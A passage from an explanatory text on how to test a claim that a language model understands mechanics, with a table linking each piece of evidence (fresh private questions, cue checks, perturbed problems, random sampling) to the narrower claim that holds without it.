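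A language model wrote these questions, and three others checked them. The researchers dropped any question on which the three disagreed. This probably removed some bad questions, but it may also have made the test too easy for M by removing good questions that language models find difficult. Schroeder and colleagues treat their scores as measures of performance, not of underlying competence.

**The tester must choose a meaning of "understands".** They might mean that M can predict how objects will move and how their motion would change if the situation were different. Someone with a model-based account would also want evidence from inside M, such as an experiment showing that altering its representation of a force changes its predictions in the right way. If understanding mechanics requires having felt a push, no written test will be enough.

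A tester who has chosen the ability to predict can use the table to compare the evidence with the claim. It lists the evidence the claim requires and how much of the claim is still supported if one piece is missing.

| Evidence | How to get it | What the claim becomes without it |
|---|---|---|
| The marks are right | Have physics teachers re-mark a sample | M gives answers that the marking program accepts |
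| M didn't memorise the answers | Write new questions and keep them private | M does well on published questions |
| The answer options contain no cues | Show M only the options and check that it does no better than chance | M can pick the right option on this test |
| M doesn't share common misconceptions | Ask questions that each misconception gets wrong | M can solve standard problems |
| M can handle changes | Alter the questions, for example by moving them to the Moon or adding air resistance | M can answer textbook questions |
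| Mistakes are rare | Draw 300 questions at random; if all the answers are right, the error rate is probably below 1% | M can often answer such questions |
| The ability is specific to mechanics | Compare M's scores in other sciences with those of similar models | M is good at science questions |
| M can use what it knows | Have it choose the push that makes a simulated ball hit a target | M can answer written questions about mechanics |

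To claim that M understands mechanics as well as a physics teacher, the tester would also have to give teachers the same questions under the same conditions.

If the company reports only that M scored 96% on a published multiple-choice test, it has shown that M usually picks the expected answer on that test. If M also does well on everything in the table, the tester can reasonably say that this version of M, without tools, understands the listed parts of mechanics in the sense that it can predict and use them. If M does well on everything except air resistance, the tester should narrow the target and claim only that M understands how objects move when air resistance is negligible. For falling objects, that is about as much as EQUATION understands.
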